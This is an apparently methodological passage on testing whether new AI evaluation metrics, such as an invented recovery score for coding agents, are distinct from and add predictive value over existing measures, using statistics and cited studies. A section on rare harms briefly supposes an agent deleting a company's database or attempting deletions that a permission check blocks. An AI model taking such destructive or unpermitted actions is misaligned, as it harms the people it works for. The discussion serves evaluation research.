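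Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that tasks share. In his model, which includes size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, it accounted for 41%. But the figure was also 41% in a version that kept the S-shaped relationship and left out size, so the drop probably came from how that relationship rescales the scores. His model also predicted withheld tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637).

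Many developers no longer publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead, using data taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. After the adjustment, the first of three factors accounted for 59.6% of the shared variance, down from 74.5%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its confidence interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7. With one row per distinct model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date may account for a good part of the general factor, but the data are too limited to show how much.

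Removing the effect of size or date from scores isn't always appropriate, because larger and newer models often really are better. It makes sense when choosing between models of the same size or from the same month, since size or date can't help with that choice, but it would discard real information when comparing models from several years.

### Why economic benchmarks failed one test and passed another

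Zhu mainly asked whether the four economic benchmarks measure something that the other eight don't. Besides comparing predictors, as described earlier, Zhu ran a structural test of whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own.

The structural test used *parallel analysis*, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by random data of the same size. A factor's *eigenvalue* is the amount of variance it accounts for, where each benchmark contributes one unit. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, above its threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Parallel analysis kept only one factor both before and after the date adjustment, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

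When Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. But that factor correlated at 0.67 with one of the others, and no rule for choosing the number of factors supported three. Zhu therefore treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on another dataset.

In the predictive test, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 compared with the simple average (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055). Scores had a variance of 1, so this is about 4% of the variance. With tree-based methods, the simple average predicted better than the three factors. Those methods fit worse, which is a reason to trust the linear result more, but the plan hadn't specified which method to use.

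Both findings can be true because the tests measure different things. A group of benchmarks forms its own factor only if it shares a large amount of variance that the rest lack, and the threshold is high with only 96 configurations. Much smaller patterns can improve a prediction. For example, if models that do unusually well on scientific coding also do slightly better on office tasks, that pattern could improve a prediction without creating a separate economic factor.

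With the same linear method, three factors also reduced the error on the other eight benchmarks by an average of 0.048, so the gain wasn't specific to economic benchmarks. This suggests that one index leaves out some information about benchmarks in general, which is a good reason to publish separate scores.

This doesn't show that the economic benchmarks add anything to the rest. If anything, a benchmark looks less new when existing ones predict its scores better. Zhu proposes that developers of new benchmarks run both tests, but acknowledges that a benchmark for a construct missing from the existing set has to be checked against an outside outcome. Such a benchmark could fail both tests because nothing else resembles it, but random scores could fail them too, so the tests alone can't distinguish the two.

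### Why a high correlation doesn't prove identity

Two measures can correlate strongly because something else affects both. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.81. They could still measure different abilities, so fine-tuning a model on one kind of task might improve one score and leave the other unchanged.

The correlation also depends on how widely the systems' scores vary. Suppose the candidate equals the comparator plus an independent ability with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the comparator has a standard deviation of 10 points across the sample, the two correlate at 0.98. Among leading models, where the comparator's standard deviation might be only 2 points, they correlate at 0.71. Yet in both samples, the candidate varies by the same amount among systems with the same comparator score. Researchers should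 therefore report that variation, in points, among systems with similar comparator scores, as well as the correlation.

The correlation between two measures can vary widely depending on the systems and dataset. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) ranked search and recommendation systems by their average result and by their worst results. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.21 among 66 systems on a search dataset and 0.91 among 21 systems on a recommendation dataset. Someone who saw only the recommendation data might have concluded that looking at worst cases was pointless.

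### Why a low correlation doesn't prove distinctness

Measures of the same construct can have a low correlation because of noise, a curved relationship or a difference in scoring format. Combining groups that should be separate can also produce a low correlation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field. The paper compares methods that explain how a predictive model uses each of its inputs, such as a person's age or income. Its new metric rebuilds the model's predictions from an explanation and scores the accuracy of the rebuilt predictions.

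One study correlated a new metric for AI explanations with five older ones in two ways. The pooled correlation combined results from all datasets, models and data splits. The within-group correlation compared the metrics' rankings of four explanation methods on one dataset, model and split at a time, then averaged the results over 1,040 such groups. The study also tested how often each metric rated an intact explanation better than a deliberately damaged version.

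| Older metric | Pooled correlation | Within-group correlation | Intact version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 | 98.0% |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 | 73.8% |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 | 95.8% |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 | 34.6% |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 | 32.4% |

The new metric and infidelity agree moderately within groups, where someone would choose between explanation methods, but look almost unrelated when the groups are pooled. Pooling hides the agreement, probably because typical infidelity values differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations. The 1,040 groups are less evidence than they seem, because they all compare the same four methods on only 13 datasets. For AI systems, researchers can make the same check by correlating two measures within model families or release periods as well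 as across all models.

The damaged explanations work like built pairs, and they lead to different conclusions from the correlations. Max-sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with the new metric within groups, yet it detected damage about as well, at 95.8% against the new metric's 96.7%. Infidelity correlated moderately with the new metric, but it rated the intact explanation as better only 34.7% of the time when the other had been damaged by shuffling its values. Selbæk and Hammer note that their test may favour the new metric, because they damaged the same curves that it uses. They don't claim that the new metric beats faithfulness correlation, which did slightly better.

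A correlation means more if researchers predict it before they see the data. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes a theory that defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and considers a measure valid if its correlations match those relations. For the recovery score, researchers could predict a strong correlation with the share of planted bugs that agents fix, a moderate one with task success, and almost none with the length of code comments. A random number would fail the first prediction, a copy of task success would fail the second, and a score that rewards long explanations would fail the third.

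## Predictive value beyond the metrics already in use

The recovery score is of practical use only if adding it to task success, cost and the capability index improves predictions of a later outcome, such as how often a programmer will have to fix an agent's code. The score could be distinct from every existing measure and still not improve those predictions.

Let $E$ be the later outcome, $g$ the list of comparators, $f$ the candidate and $m$ a measure of how good a set of predictions is. The candidate's *added value* is

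$$\Delta(f) = m(E \mid g, f) - m(E \mid g).$$

To calculate the added value, researchers fit one formula that predicts $E$ from the comparators and another that also uses the candidate, then compare the two sets of predictions. If the outcome is yes or no, $m$ is often the AUC. For example, if the comparators alone give an AUC of 0.80 and adding the candidate raises it to 0.83, the added value is 0.03. Unlike Zhu's prediction of one benchmark from others, this method requires an outcome from outside the set of benchmarks.

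### Conditions for a meaningful gain

Both formulas have to predict cases that were not used to fit them. Related cases, such as ten jobs from one software project, should all go in either the fitting data or the test data.

Any predictive value the candidate shares with the comparators counts as theirs. Hunsley and Meyer give an example in which test A explains 15% of the variance in an outcome, test B explains 20%, and the two together explain 24%. B therefore adds only 9 percentage points for someone who already uses A, because the other 11 overlap with A. Whether 9 points justify using B depends partly on the resources it requires. As explained earlier, a noisy comparator can make even a duplicate measure appear to add something.

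Researchers also have to *seal* the outcome by computing it from material that neither the tested system nor the scorer has seen. Hunsley and Meyer describe two faults that sealing is meant to prevent. *Criterion contamination* occurs when the candidate measure's results influence the outcome. For example, an intelligence test will predict teachers' ratings of their pupils' intelligence too well if the teachers have already seen the test results. *Source overlap* occurs when the same source supplies both the score and the outcome. If psychologists diagnose teenagers by interviewing their parents, a questionnaire for parents will have an unfair advantage over one for teachers, because the parents are partly repeating themselves. The recovery score would have this advantage if researchers used the same software tests to judge both whether an agent had repaired an error and whether its code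 needed fixing later.

Medical researchers have a similar standard for biomarkers, such as the level of a protein in the blood. *Pivotal Evaluation of the Accuracy of a Biomarker* (Pepe, Feng and colleagues, 2008) recommends collecting specimens before anyone knows which patients have the disease, and having the laboratory analyse them blind.

### How large a gain is worth having

Even a tiny gain can be statistically significant in a large enough study, so significance doesn't show that a gain is worth having. Hunsley and Meyer knew of no guidelines for how large a gain should be in psychological testing, so they proposed one. Their guideline uses the *semipartial correlation*, which is the square root of the increase in $R^2$ when a new measure is added to the prediction formula.

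They start from a typical correlation of .30 between a predictor and an outcome in the behavioural sciences. One such predictor explains 9% of the variance, and two independent ones explain 18%. A third usually overlaps with the first two, so they consider a semipartial correlation of .15 to .20 a reasonable contribution from it. This adds between 2.25% and 4% of the variance and raises the overall correlation from about .42 to between .45 and .47. The benchmark is a convention based on psychological studies, and nobody has shown that it suits AI systems.

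Researchers in hiring have tried to put a value on gains in prediction more directly. Hunsley and Meyer cite a review in which general mental ability tests correlated with job performance at .51, and adding a sample of the applicant's work raised the correlation to .63. The review treated this 24% increase as an equal increase in the value of the selection procedure. A reviewer of Hunsley and Meyer's paper called this controversial because it ignores everything else that affects whether a procedure is useful.

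A measure that improves a statistical formula's predictions may not improve people's decisions, because people combine information less consistently than formulas do. Researchers can test whether it does by giving the score to some decision-makers but not others. In one small study that Hunsley and Meyer describe, six junior doctors diagnosed 13 patients and were more accurate when they also had the results of a personality questionnaire.

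### What a judge added to outcome and cost

A *trajectory* is the record of everything an agent did on a task. Many researchers have proposed scores for trajectories, arguing that success rates miss how an agent works. According to *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nobody had measured what such a score adds once people know the outcome and the cost.

They had agents write regression tests, which are small programs that should fail while a bug is present and pass once someone has fixed it. Each agent got the code of a Python project with an unfixed bug, a description of the bug, and tools for reading files and running tests. Three Qwen3 language models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced 1,255 trajectories on 158 tasks from seven projects.

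Before a fix exists, a developer can see only whether the submitted test runs and whether it fails. Yan and colleagues used this visible outcome, along with tokens, time and number of turns, as the comparators. For the sealed outcome, they counted a test as good if it passed on code with the real fix, gave the same result when that run was repeated, and still failed on code with an unrelated change. The agents produced 722 tests that ran and failed on the buggy code, but only 208 of them were good, so the visible outcome left plenty for another score to predict.

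The candidate measure was a rating by a language-model judge. The judge read each trajectory, including the finished test, and scored five qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the five scores. They tried five versions of the judge on the same trajectories.

| Judge | AUC alone | Added value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
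| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Of the five judges, only the 32B judge had clear added value. Letting the 14B judge reason before scoring improved its AUC but not its added value, so it seems to have become better at predicting what outcome and cost already predicted. Yan and colleagues also compared the judges directly, because one clear result and four unclear ones don't prove a difference. The 32B judge led each of the others by 0.027 to 0.036, and every interval excluded zero.

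A second family of models gave similar results, with Gemma-3-27B adding 0.049 and Gemma-3-12B adding 0.003. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion at a time, added just 0.010, so total size alone doesn't determine how much a judge adds.

A result of "no clear gain" is informative only if the method could have detected a gain. Yan and colleagues checked this by planting an artificial score with the same AUC as the 32B judge. It added 0.053 on average, and the method detected it in all 15 trials. A weaker planted score, with an AUC of 0.650, added 0.024 and was also detected every time. The smaller judges' estimates all lie just below 0.024, so these judges may add real value that is too small for this study to detect. These planted scores were nearly independent of outcome and cost. When a planted score correlated at 0.61 with the prediction from outcome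 and cost, the method never detected it, although such a score would have less to add.

### Where the judge's gain came from

The result depends heavily on what the comparators include.

| Comparators | AUC without the judge | AUC with the judge | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outcome | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.152 |
| Visible outcome and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.050 |
| Visible outcome, cost and eight counts | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.020 |

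The judge would have seemed to add three times as much if cost had not been among the comparators. The eight counts in the last row are simple facts about the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it read and how often it ran a test. With these counts in the formula, the 32B judge added only 0.020 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.048), and Yan and colleagues conclude that counting can recover most of what the judge contributes.

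The AUCs don't support this conclusion very well. If the counts contained the same information as the judge's rating, adding them to outcome and cost should have raised the AUC from 0.826 towards the 0.876 achieved by adding the rating, but it rose only to 0.827. The rating's added value shrank because adding the counts to outcome, cost and the rating lowered the AUC from 0.876 to 0.847. The counts may have fitted quirks of particular projects that didn't apply to the project left out. Predicting the judge's rating from the eight counts would test more directly whether they duplicate it.

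It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the agent's way of working. Yan and colleagues always gave the judge the finished test, and never tried a judge that had only that. Specificity was the most predictive of the five marks, with an AUC of 0.753, but it is also part of the definition of the sealed outcome. The mark for recovery, which is closest to the invented recovery score, had an AUC of 0.517 and added nothing. But the judge gave most trajectories the lowest mark for recovery, so this is weak evidence about recovery scores in general. Among published trajectory metrics, two that assess what the finished work does added 0.053 and 0.034, while TRACE, which scores features such as efficiency, added −0.006.

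In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the 32B judge the visible outcome. The judge's standalone AUC rose by 0.103, from 0.728 to 0.831. Showing it the real fix instead changed the AUC by 0.016, and hiding all the agent's tool output changed it by −0.010, neither clearly different from zero. Someone comparing two judges by standalone AUC could therefore mistake access to the outcome for skill. The judge's added value over the comparators barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.056, because the comparators already included the visible outcome. Subtracting the comparators' AUC protects against this kind of leak as long as they include the information the judge was given.

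The amount the judge added also varied widely between agents, around the average of 0.050. It added 0.110 on trajectories from the smallest agent, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on those from the two larger ones, and neither of the lower figures was clearly above zero. Outcome and cost predicted the sealed outcome much less well for the smallest agent, which left more for the judge to add.

The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Two projects supplied 91% of the good tests, another supplied only one, and two supplied none. The researchers fitted their formulas on some projects and tested them on another, so the evidence that the gain carries over to new projects comes mainly from two projects. All the tasks involved writing regression tests, and the study can't show what judges above 32 billion parameters would add.

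Whether a gain of 0.050 is worth the cost of running a judge depends on the decision. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) makes a similar point about predictors in general, and compares two predictors by the largest advantage one can give over the other across all decisions of a standard size. Suppose a team uses Yan and colleagues' formula to discard the less promising half of all trajectories. With outcome and cost alone, it would keep 93.3% of the good tests. Adding the judge would raise that to 97.1%, about eight more of the 208. The judge helped much less in choosing the best of several attempts at one task, where the gain was 0.006.

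### Why matched samples exaggerate added value

Yan and colleagues also examined 46 matched pairs. In each, the same agent had tried the same task twice with the same visible outcome, but only one attempt had produced a good test. The 32B judge rated the good test higher in 26 pairs, lower in nine, and the same in 11. If each tie counts as half, the judge favored the good test in 68.5% of pairs. The pairs weren't matched on cost, but they are fairly good evidence that the judge detects something the visible outcome doesn't show.

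The percentage of matched pairs that the candidate measure ranks correctly can't be converted into the predictive value it adds to the comparator. The two members of a pair have equal comparator scores by design, so the comparator ranks them no better than chance, however well it predicts the outcome outside these pairs. The whole difference from 0.50 is therefore attributed to the candidate.

Suppose a comparator has an AUC of 0.80 among all agents, and a candidate has an AUC of 0.65. Researchers match agents that turned out well with agents that turned out badly but had the same comparator score. In the matched sample, the comparator's AUC falls to 0.50, and the candidate seems to add 0.15.

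To find the gain among all agents, assume that both scores have normal distributions with equal variances in the two outcome classes, and that they are independent within each class. Let $\mu$ be the distance between a score's averages in the two classes, in standard deviations. The AUC formula in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* then becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

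where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 1.19 and an AUC of 0.65 to a distance of 0.54. The best combination of two independent scores has a distance of

$$\sqrt{1.19^2 + 0.54^2} \approx 1.31,$$

which gives an AUC of about 0.82. The true added value is 0.023, so the matched sample exaggerated it more than sixfold. The better the comparator, the greater the exaggeration.

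| Comparator's AUC among all agents | AUC with the candidate | True added value | Apparent added value in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.678 | 0.078 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.742 | 0.042 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.823 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.910 | 0.010 | 0.15 |

Biomarker researchers face the same problem because they often compare patients with healthy people who have similar risk factors. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) used simulations and data on critically ill patients to measure the effect of this matching. Matching made a biomarker look worse by itself but exaggerated what it added to the risk factors by a factor of 2 to 10. In some examples it reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. In a podcast from the journal Clinical Chemistry, the biostatistician Michael Pencina agreed that the paper helps explain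 why the search for heart-disease biomarkers had produced so little.

The calculation above assumes that the two scores are independent within each class. Bansal, Kerr and Pepe (2012), in *Further insight into the incremental value of new markers*, show that correlated measures can add much more than independent ones. With AUCs of 0.80 and 0.65 and a correlation of −0.5 within each class, the combined AUC would be about 0.90. With a correlation of 0.5, it would stay at 0.80 and the candidate would add nothing. Researchers therefore need to measure both scores on the same cases, because they can't work out the added value from the two separate AUCs.

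The simplest solution is to estimate added value on a random sample of the systems or jobs of interest, and to keep matched pairs for testing whether the candidate is distinct. If only a matched sample is available, researchers can correct the estimate with data on the whole population. *Epigenome-wide discovery and evaluation of leukocyte DNA methylation markers*, a study of blood markers for colorectal cancer, did this because matching had removed the link between cancer and both age and sex. The correction takes the odds from the matched sample, removes the part due to the matched risk factors, and replaces it with the odds for those risk factors in the population.

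Suppose a high recovery score doubles the odds of a good outcome among matched coding agents. If agents with a certain success rate and cost have a 10% chance of a good outcome in the population, their odds are 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%. To estimate the AUC for the whole population, researchers must also weight the matched agents so that their success rates and costs reflect those of coding agents in general.

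Matching can still save work. *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013) covers studies where researchers know the existing predictors for everyone but measure the new one for only some people. Choosing those people by matching made most estimates of added value more precise and some less precise. A team that already has success and cost for thousands of jobs could run an expensive judge on a matched subset, as long as it uses the full records to correct the result.

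### Predicting something other than the intended outcome

A candidate measure can improve predictions for the wrong reason. For example, the recovery score might predict later repairs only because one developer's agents have high recovery scores and also come with better instructions for users. Researchers can use Coston's test, mentioned earlier, to check whether the score predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it shouldn't predict.

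The test first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, converting it into the probabilities that best suit that outcome. It then calculates the *loss* for every person and every outcome. The loss is low when the score gave a high probability to what actually happened. If the score predicts the unintended outcome at least as well as the intended ones, the unintended outcome shouldn't tend to have the highest loss. The score passes if the unintended outcome's loss ranks higher than chance would explain.

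The admissions model mentioned earlier passed for gender but not for race. It used law students' entrance-test scores and earlier grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The intended outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three, gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. Race, recorded only as white or non-white, was the best-predicted outcome for 91%.

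The result for race is less informative than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. Ignoring the model and giving everyone a 93% probability of being white would produce an average loss of about 0.25, while giving everyone a 50% probability of above-median grades would produce a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore seem easier to predict than grades even from a score that contained no information, and recalibration doesn't remove this effect. A version of the model trained to hide race cut the correlation between its predictions and race from 0.39 to 0.10 but failed the test just as clearly.

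The AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, and it gives better grounds for concern. The original model's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar exam, 0.65 and 0.63 for the two measures of grades, and 0.50 for gender. Researchers who use Coston's test on a lopsided outcome could first divide each loss by the loss from always guessing the average rate, to compare outcomes more fairly.

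Coston also examined COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS predicted whether someone would be arrested again within two years with an AUC of 0.70, and whether they were under 25 with an AUC of 0.69. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicted arrest better than it predicted youth. A natural next step would be to add age to the comparators and measure what COMPAS still contributes.

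### Harms that leave no outcomes to predict

Critics can object that this approach doesn't work for the harms people worry about most. An agent may delete a company's database only once in a million jobs, and some feared harms have never happened, so there are few or no outcomes to predict.

For rare events, the objection is largely right. The precision of an AUC depends mainly on the number of cases in the rarer class. With ten harmful cases and any number of harmless ones, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the gain from Yan and colleagues' best judge. If the harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, finding even ten cases takes about 100,000 conversations. Hunsley and Meyer cite a textbook warning that a valid test may improve the prediction of very rare events, but probably only by an extremely small amount.

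Rarity also means that most warnings can be false, even from a score that separates harmful and harmless conversations very well. Suppose a score flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. The score could still be useful if a second check takes little effort, but its warnings alone would not justify shutting down an agent automatically.

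Researchers can often study a milder, more frequent event. For example, few agents delete databases, but many may attempt deletions that a permission check blocks. If a score improves the prediction of blocked attempts, concluding that it also improves the prediction of real deletions requires assuming that the same failures cause both. Yan and colleagues point out that clinical statisticians have often found that a convenient early measurement can't replace the outcome that matters, so researchers should argue for this assumption. Using several milder outcomes with different weaknesses strengthens the argument.

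Simulations are another substitute. Researchers can give an agent chances to cause harm in an imitation of a company's systems and count how often it does. This produces many outcomes, which researchers can keep sealed. The results support claims about the agent's behavior in the simulation, but the agent may behave differently in real use. Similarly, probes trained on constructed examples of unfaithful reasoning often failed on natural ones.

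Matched pairs with planted differences can show that a candidate measures the intended property, and other tests can show that existing measures miss it. If the harm has never happened, the link from the property to the harm needs a separate argument, for example about what an agent with that property could do. Together, the test results and this argument may justify monitoring the property, especially if the harm would be severe and the measure takes few resources to run. They don't justify a numerical claim about how much the measure improves the prediction of harm.

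### Measures that explain without predicting

A measure might also be worth adding if it explains results that people can already predict. Hunsley and Meyer note that some researchers study incremental validity for conceptual reasons, such as testing a theory, rather than for practical prediction. In their example from therapy, watching a client who reports social anxiety may add little to the diagnosis, because the client's own account is usually enough. But it may help a therapist decide whether to work on the client's social skills.

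The same could be true of coding agents. The two agents described earlier both had 80% task success, but one made errors on 20% of jobs and repaired none, while the other made errors on 80% and repaired three quarters. If task success alone predicts how much fixing their code will need later, the recovery score adds nothing to that prediction, but it does suggest different improvements for the two agents. In the earlier formula, $s = 1 - e(1-r)$, raising the share of errors repaired by ten percentage points increases success by $0.1e$, which is 2 points for the first agent and 8 for the second.

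An explanation of this kind can justify adding a measure, but only if it makes a prediction that could be wrong, because people can use almost any number, even a random one, to tell a plausible story about why two agents differ. To test the explanation here, researchers could give both agents a tool that raises their repair rates by ten points without changing how often they make errors, and see whether the second agent gains about four times as much. If both gain the same amount, the explanation is wrong and developers shouldn't use the recovery score to decide what to improve.

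## The whole test on one worked example

Suppose a team wants to publish the recovery score, the share of a coding agent's errors that the agent notices and repairs. The team can test the score in four steps: predict it from rival measures, try it on matched pairs, compare it with the best rival on the same pairs, and check whether it improves predictions of a later outcome. The recovery score data in this example are invented, but figures from named studies are real.

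### What the team writes down first

The team has to decide what counts as a repair. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,403 errors that four agents made on computer and web tasks. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without help. In 172 of those cases, the agent never visibly noticed the error, which disappeared as the agent continued the task. If these don't count as repairs, the share falls to 39%. The recovery score counts only repairs in which the agent noticed the error, so the team includes that requirement in the score's definition.

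Task success will probably be a strong rival. Duan and colleagues found that, among attempts with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved every error and 20.6% when they resolved none. Tool logs supply another rival. *LiveClawBench* (2026) counts how often an agent responds to a failed command by changing it or switching tools, instead of repeating it or giving up. The team includes this count because it requires no human labour, although it ignores whether the change works.

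| Part of the plan | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among agents with equal task success, the recovery score identifies the one that repairs more of its errors, and does so better than existing measures combined |
| Rivals | Task success, cost per job, capability index, release date, steps per job, the tool-log count, and the best formula that combines them |
| Equivalence margin | 3 percentage points of task success |
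| Later outcome | Whether a programmer has to fix the agent's code within a month, from records that stay sealed until all scores are final |
| Smallest differences that matter | 10 percentage points in pairs ordered correctly, and 0.01 in AUC |
| Ties | A tied pair counts as wrong |
| Stopping rule | 40 agents and 12 pairs, with no additions after anyone has seen a result |

If two agents each succeed on about 80% of jobs and their results correlate at 0.5, an equivalence test needs about 1,500 shared jobs for an 80% chance of confirming that their success rates match. When agents err on 40% of jobs, a 3-point difference in success could change recovery by 0.075. The team therefore accepts only pairs of agents whose repair rates differ by at least 0.15 according to independent evidence.

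The way ties are counted can determine whether a result is statistically significant. When Yan and colleagues tested their judge on 46 matched pairs, they left the 11 ties out of the significance test and got a p-value of 0.006. Counting the ties as wrong would have raised it to about 0.46.

Other choices matter just as much. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether showing a language model a number pulls its estimates towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Vaccaro asks researchers to register their pilot work too, including how many prompts they tried, since they may have chosen the final prompt because it gave the result they expected.

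A plan also makes later changes visible. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, registered a rule that excluded empty answers. The published analysis instead gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4, when the hypothesis required only a median above 0.5. The paper discloses this change and reports that GPT-5.2's result would not have been significant under the registered rule (p = 0.08). *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used software that blocked an experiment from starting unless its plan matched the committed version. It also ruled out stopping early because a result had become significant.

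### Predicting the score from its rivals

The team runs all 40 agents and predicts each one's recovery score with a formula fitted to other agents. In these invented data, the rivals predict 70% of the variance, and the recovery score has a reliability of 0.85. Of the 30% that the rivals leave unexplained, 15 percentage points are noise, which leaves

$$0.85 - 0.70 = 0.15.$$

On these estimates, at most 15% of the variance is both stable and unexplained. The true figure could be lower, because a better formula or a rival measure the team overlooked might predict some of what remains. If recovery scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across the agents, the stable unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.08. Two agents with the same predicted score would then typically differ by roughly 0.1 in true recovery, which is large enough to be interesting.

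With 40 agents, however, the 95% interval for the predicted share runs from about 51% to 83%. Even if the reliability is exactly 0.85, the stable unexplained share could be from 2% to 34%.

The reliability estimate also has to account for the noise from giving agents different jobs. Yan and colleagues reran two of their judges on the same trajectories and found reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.88, but such reruns measure only how consistently a judge scores the same work. If the team used a figure like that, it would mistake differences between jobs for stable differences between agents.

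The measure may capture something new, but this step can't show that the unexplained part has anything to do with recovery. It could instead reflect another stable trait, such as an agent's habit of writing long logs.

### Twelve matched pairs

The team next sorts 24 of the agents into 12 independent pairs matched on task success. Three human annotators read the logs with the agents' names removed and judge which agent in each pair repairs more of its errors.

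Duan and colleagues offer a good procedure for this. For every error, they wrote down the observable state that would show the agent had resolved it. Three researchers then checked when the error began and whether that state occurred. These reviewers could see labels proposed by two language models, which may have influenced their judgments. In this example, the team's annotators see neither proposed labels nor recovery scores.

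| Score (invented results) | Pairs ordered correctly | One-sided p-value | 95% interval for the long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery score | 10 of 12 | 0.019 | 52% to 98% |
| Combined rival | 7 of 12 | 0.387 | 28% to 85% |
| Metadata alone | 6 of 12 | 0.613 | 21% to 79% |

The recovery score does better than random scores would, according to the sign test. The result is also good evidence that the score isn't a copy of task success, since the agents in each pair have nearly equal task success. The metadata classifier is exactly at chance, but 12 pairs are too few to rule out leakage. A classifier that was right 65% of the time in the long run would have about a 21% chance of getting six or fewer pairs right.

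Matching on task success puts the combined rival at a disadvantage, as in any matched sample, but the pairs are still a fair test for someone choosing between equally successful agents.

Readers also can't tell from a correct ordering how many errors the agents repair. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) proves that two options with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of wins and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%. The gap in successes has the same distribution for both pairs, because the first pair's failure rates, 10% and 20%, are the second pair's success rates in reverse order. The team should therefore publish the repair rates as well, since a user may not want either agent if they repair only 20% and 10% of their errors.

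### Comparing the recovery score with its rival

The recovery score's result is significant and the combined rival's isn't, but this doesn't show that the recovery score is better, because equally good measures can easily give one significant result and one non-significant one. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that two identical experiments could give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, because their estimates would be only 1.1 standard errors apart.

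Researchers often make this mistake. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, only 29% of the relevant analyses directly tested whether a treatment affected males and females differently. The most common alternative was to note that the effect was significant in one sex but not the other.

A direct comparison uses both scores' results on each pair:

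| Invented results | Rival correct | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery score correct | 6 | 4 |
| Recovery score wrong | 1 | 1 |

The seven pairs on which both scores are right or both are wrong can't show which is better. Four of the other five favour the recovery score and one favours the rival. If the two scores were equally good, each of these five pairs would be equally likely to favour either. The exact McNemar test therefore gives a two-sided p-value of

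$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{5}{0}+\binom{5}{1}}{2^5} = \frac{12}{32} = 0.375.$$

The team has not shown that the recovery score is better. Its share of correctly ordered pairs was 25 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 9 points lower to 59 points higher. The two measures disagreed on only five pairs, and even if all five had favoured the recovery score, the exact p-value would have been 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

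A less strict version of the test would not change this conclusion. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions and found the exact one too cautious. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 5/32, from the exact p-value and gives 0.219. The team should choose the version in advance, because the choice can change the conclusion. If all five pairs had gone the same way, the mid-p value would have been 0.031.

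The same proportions over 36 pairs would be 12 against 3, with an exact p-value of 0.035. But a study with 36 pairs might not reproduce those proportions. If they were the true long-run rates, the exact test would be significant only about 58% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 55 pairs, or 110 agents if the team uses each agent once.

The team can at least reduce annotation by running both scores on every matched pair and asking people to judge only the pairs that the scores order differently. With 20 such pairs, the recovery score would need to be right on at least 15 (two-sided p = 0.041). If its true accuracy on these disagreements is 80%, it has about an 80% chance of reaching that number. The team would still need around 48 matched pairs to find 20 disagreements, but annotators could skip the other 28.

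### Predicting later fixes

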